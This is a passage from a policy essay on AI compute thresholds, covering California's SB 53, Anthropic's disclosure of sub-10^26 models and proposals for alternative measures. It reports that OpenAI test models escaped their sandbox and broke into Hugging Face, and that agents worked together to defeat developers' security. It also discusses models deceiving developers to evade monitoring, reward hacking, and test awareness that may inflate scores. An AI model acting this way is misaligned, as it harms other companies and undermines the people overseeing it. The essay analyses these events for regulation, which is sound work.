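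The figure includes post-training, so Anthropic did not get below the threshold by leaving out reinforcement learning. But it is unclear whether it also includes compute for synthetic data, or for a larger model that helped with training. Nesov suspects that one of the Opus models learned partly from Mythos. If Anthropic counted only the Opus model's own training, the total would be lower than under the European rules, which count compute for synthetic data.

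Number formats add another uncertainty, which Brundage and colleagues described in 2020. By Nesov's figures, Nvidia's new Rubin chips perform about 4.4 times as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones in the same time, so a developer that trained in 8-bit format would record several times as many operations for the same hours on the same chips. Nesov had guessed that Anthropic used about 3 × 10^26 8-bit operations for the first training of its Opus 4 models. He now thinks it more likely that the company used 16-bit operations and about half as many chips.

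Anthropic had been asking lawmakers to lower the threshold since June, so it had an interest in the disclosure. The admission is still fairly credible, because a company that presents itself as careful about safety would find it awkward to announce that the main American safety laws do not cover much of its model range. Records would be better evidence. A government with access to cloud bills could at least confirm the upper limit that Egan and Heim described, although a company's total compute use would be far too large to show whether one model was above 10^26.

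The news alarmed people who want an international ceiling on training. backslashN argued that such agreements rely on monitoring every cluster large enough to train a dangerous model, and that smaller, unmonitored clusters might already be enough. Another commenter concluded that secret projects would be easier than the planners had assumed, so a pause could not last as long. Nesov was less pessimistic. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations and methods discovered since are three times as efficient, a rival would still need 10^26 to match it, 100 times the 10^24 ceiling that some researchers have proposed. Both the operation count and the efficiency gain are guesses.

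### Why SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face break-in

SB 53 had already failed to cover the summer's most serious AI incident before Anthropic's disclosure. In late July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped from their isolated test environment, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that no disclosure rule applied and that OpenAI itself revealed the event. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days.

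It would be natural to blame the compute threshold. But a company has to report an incident under SB 53 only if two conditions hold. The model must be a frontier model, which means more than 10^26 operations, and the event must be a "critical safety incident". The law recognises four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's parameters, or tampering with or theft of them, that results in death or bodily injury;
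- harm from a catastrophic risk, which is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

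A break-in that injures nobody and does less than $1 billion of damage cannot meet any condition that depends on harm. The deception condition comes closest, since the models did get around OpenAI's controls, but it requires deception of the developer and evidence of a much higher risk of catastrophe. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports the state's position that the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. "Threshold" could mean the compute threshold, but the definition of an incident is enough to explain the state's conclusion.

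OpenAI has not published the compute used for the two models, so the first condition might have failed as well. But a state that lowered the threshold to 10^25, or even to zero, without changing the definition would still not have heard about the break-in from OpenAI.

OpenAI's own proposed changes to SB 53 fit this reading. The company had opposed the law, but in August it asked California to extend it to frontier models still in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor those models for serious incidents. These would include conduct that could bypass another company's security controls and expose its confidential information, which fairly describes what happened to Hugging Face. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development, and none of these changes required a different compute threshold.

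Scott Wiener, who wrote both of California's bills, says Governor Newsom should have signed the earlier one, SB 1047. That bill had the same 10^26 threshold and added a cost test, so any advantage it had could not have come from its compute threshold.

Even if California widened its definition of an incident, Anthropic would have no duty under SB 53 to report that one of its models trained with less than 10^26 operations had broken into another company. OpenAI's amendments concern frontier models, which the law would still define by compute.

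### California's two November reports

The summer's incidents led Newsom to order a review in September. California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) describes SB 53 as setting baseline requirements and refers to AI agents that at times worked together to defeat their developers' security. The Government Operations Agency delivered its report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November after consulting four outside experts, including the Stanford philosopher Rob Reich and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield.

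According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the recommendations include baseline state standards for all AI companies, independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment, and reporting of more kinds of safety incident. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Johnson (2026), in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, adds that officials could order an emergency shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system.

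None of the recommendations in the governor's announcement relies on training compute. Testing at every stage would have brought the two OpenAI models under supervision before they escaped, and standards for all companies would cover the Claude models below 10^26. But a rule for "all AI companies" would also apply to a start-up with three employees, and lawmakers would need a way to decide how much testing it must pay for. If they want to exempt it, they will need a threshold, whether of compute, revenue or capability.

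Two laws that Newsom signed in September could make the testing more practical. One creates a framework for certifying independent organisations that check AI systems for safety, and the other creates a state registry of AI auditors. Both would strengthen the evaluations that a compute filter depends on.

The Carnegie Endowment published its own report, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), eight days before the state's. Written by Ziosi, Scott Singer, who led the project, and 11 others, it is a guide to implementing SB 53 and similar laws. It defends the basic approach, in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence while government bodies check their claims. It is more cautious than the governor's agency about which companies the law should cover. It lists that question among the early choices likely to shape how California manages risk for years, alongside how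 much detail to require from companies and how to sort incident reports.

The Carnegie group also thinks that California must make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and that the state should not stop at SB 53. Starting with incident reporting seems better, because the state knows from the Hugging Face case that its reporting rule is too narrow and can fix it without first agreeing on a new definition of a frontier model.

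### The dispute over 10^25

Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold for large developers from 10^26 to 10^25 operations. The disclosure in December strengthened the case for this change considerably, because a threshold of 10^25 would probably cover many of the models that Anthropic says were trained with less than 10^26, unless "far less" means less than a tenth of that.

David Sacks, the former Trump adviser, objects that 10^25 operations is about a hundredth of frontier scale and that a threshold there would bring start-ups under the rules. That implies a frontier model takes about 10^27 operations. If "frontier" refers to capability, Anthropic's disclosure contradicts his figure, since some of the models that advanced the frontier took less than 10^26. For those models, 10^25 is more than a tenth of the training compute.

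The figure is more defensible for the largest training runs. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next big pre-training run, which the company has postponed to January 2027, will take about 1.5 × 10^27 operations. So Sacks may be roughly right about the size of the biggest models in preparation but wrong about how much compute a company needs to compete with them, two questions that were nearly the same in 2024.

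A threshold of 10^25 operations would no longer be enough to exempt start-ups, because that much compute costs around $4 million in 2026 at the rates in the previous section. But Anthropic's proposal is for large developers. If "large" keeps its meaning in SB 53, the heavier duties would apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A start-up with $40 million in revenue that trained a model with 2 × 10^25 operations would be exempt from them.

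Sacks would have a stronger case against a law that lowered the threshold for everybody. Lowering it in SB 53 would give the same start-up the lighter duties of a frontier developer, and those duties would become heavier if the definition of an incident grew as wide as OpenAI wants. His objection also applies to a start-up that a large company controls, because SB 53 counts the revenue of affiliates. Like the European law, a federal law with a threshold of 10^25 and no test of company size would do what Sacks fears.

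His other complaint, that the change would help richer developers, is harder to support when the heavier duties apply only to them. They could gain if investors or customers took regulation as a mark of quality, but that advantage would be small compared with the cost of compliance.

Lowering the threshold would solve the problem only temporarily. If algorithms become six times as efficient each year, a tenfold cut compensates for about 15 months of progress. If they become 2.5 times as efficient each year, it compensates for about two and a half years. Legislators who began work on the change in June 2026 could easily take much of that time to pass it.

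The number of models covered would also grow, because far more models are above 10^25 than above 10^26. The revenue test would exclude some of the additional models, but nobody has published how many. Outside estimates of training compute also need revision. McCandlish says that people tend to overestimate the figures for Claude, and an overestimate may put a model on the wrong side of either threshold.

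California's Department of Technology must deliver its first yearly recommendations on the law's definitions by 1 January 2027. Section 22757.14 of the state's Business and Professions Code lists widely accepted international standards among the things the definitions should reflect. The European threshold is the most obvious candidate, which gives supporters of 10^25 an argument that does not depend on Anthropic's word.

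### What Kaplan would measure instead

Kaplan's article is mainly a reply to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had proposed in November that AI companies pace their work by pre-training loss. Companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and none would go past a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. This restraint would demand much more of companies than a duty to report, but the argument about what to measure also applies to legal thresholds.

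Loss has some of the same advantages as compute. It is a single number that reflects broad capability, and it keeps falling after ordinary tests have become too easy. A company can measure it before starting reinforcement learning, which Pachocki regards as the riskier stage.

Kaplan thinks loss would make a poor limit. It ignores the gains from reinforcement learning, as the figures for four OpenAI models show. The capability index is Anthropic's own version of the one Epoch AI publishes, and 机器之心 gives these values:

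| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit set at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had the same loss, 0.279, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5. OpenAI's losses also can't be compared with Anthropic's, because OpenAI measured some of them on its own code. A common limit would require testing models on the same text.

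Loss is also easy to manipulate. A developer could change how it reduces the learning rate at the end of training, or add a different training objective, to report a higher loss without weakening the finished model. Customers would not notice, because they never see the loss. To make a model look weaker on a capability index, a developer would have to sell a worse product or lie about it. Training compute is harder to manipulate than loss but easier than a capability index. Heim and Koessler were right that a developer using the same methods cannot cut compute without reducing performance, but Anthropic's developers improved their methods and cut compute without reducing performance.

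Kaplan also objects that companies would respond to a limit on pre-training by using smaller models with much more intensive reinforcement learning, which he suspects is more dangerous. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, and one badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores. In automated tests of four Claude models that went through post-training together, the misbehaviour score fell as the pre-trained model got larger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this result preliminary. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested, which may explain its better score.

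If the pattern is real, it further complicates using compute as a measure of risk, because the larger models behaved better. However, the scores do not measure the greater harm those models could do if they misbehaved.

In place of a limit on loss, Kaplan proposes a set of measures. Companies would keep loss as an early warning, and add a capability index for finished models, internal tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measurements of how far AI is speeding up AI research and how much humans still supervise it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had already suggested publishing three figures of the company-wide kind, including how the company divides its compute. For a threshold, the important question is when each figure becomes available:

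| Measure | Earliest time a developer has it | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training, as an estimate | An upper limit, from cloud bills or chip counts |
| Pre-training loss | During pre-training, though developers can forecast it | Little without access to the model |
| Capability index | After post-training | The score of any released model |
| Ability to evade monitoring | Once there is a model to test | Little without access to internal tests |
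| AI's contribution to AI research | At any time | Little without access to the company |

Only the last of Kaplan's measures is available before a particular model exists, because it describes the company, not the model. A regulator could use it to decide which companies to watch, and then know about their next training runs in advance. But this measure is also the hardest to verify. When METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also notes that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about what it meant.

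Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who could test unreleased models with access similar to that of employees. Anthropic's chief executive has also proposed that a company wait some days after training a new frontier model before using it for capabilities research. Both ideas would give evaluators time with a finished model, but would not give a government advance notice that a company was about to train one.

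### The effect on each function

Anthropic's disclosure weakens the threshold most as a way to identify frontier models. If models trained below 10^26 can advance the frontier, a regulator that looks only above that level will miss them. Tying the threshold to the largest training run would not help, because the threshold would rise as the largest run grew, leaving efficient models of the same quality even further below it.

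The disclosure also undermines the threshold's use as an initial filter, though less completely. A filter can miss some models and still be useful, but some of the models this one missed advanced the frontier. The problem is smaller because their developer, Anthropic, is well known. California can identify the company from any one model above 10^26, and could then change SB 53 to extend its duties to its other models. A threshold of 10^25 would restore much of the filter for a year or two.

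Start-ups still fall outside the American rules because training with 10^26 operations costs too much for them, and nothing in Anthropic's figures suggests otherwise. The proposal to lower the threshold would end this protection, and start-ups would then need a revenue test to exempt them.

Of the reasons given for using compute thresholds, the one that held up best in 2026 is that compute can be known before training. Anthropic could have told California the planned compute of each of these models in advance, whereas nothing on Kaplan's list can be measured until a model exists. Outside estimates, which Whittlestone and Clark had wanted governments to rely on, held up less well, since the best-informed outsiders had overestimated Claude's compute. A government that wants to know a model's training compute will have to require the company to report it.

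The Hugging Face break-in does not affect any of the four functions. OpenAI did not report it to the state under SB 53 because the law defined an incident too narrowly, and a threshold can only determine whose incidents count.
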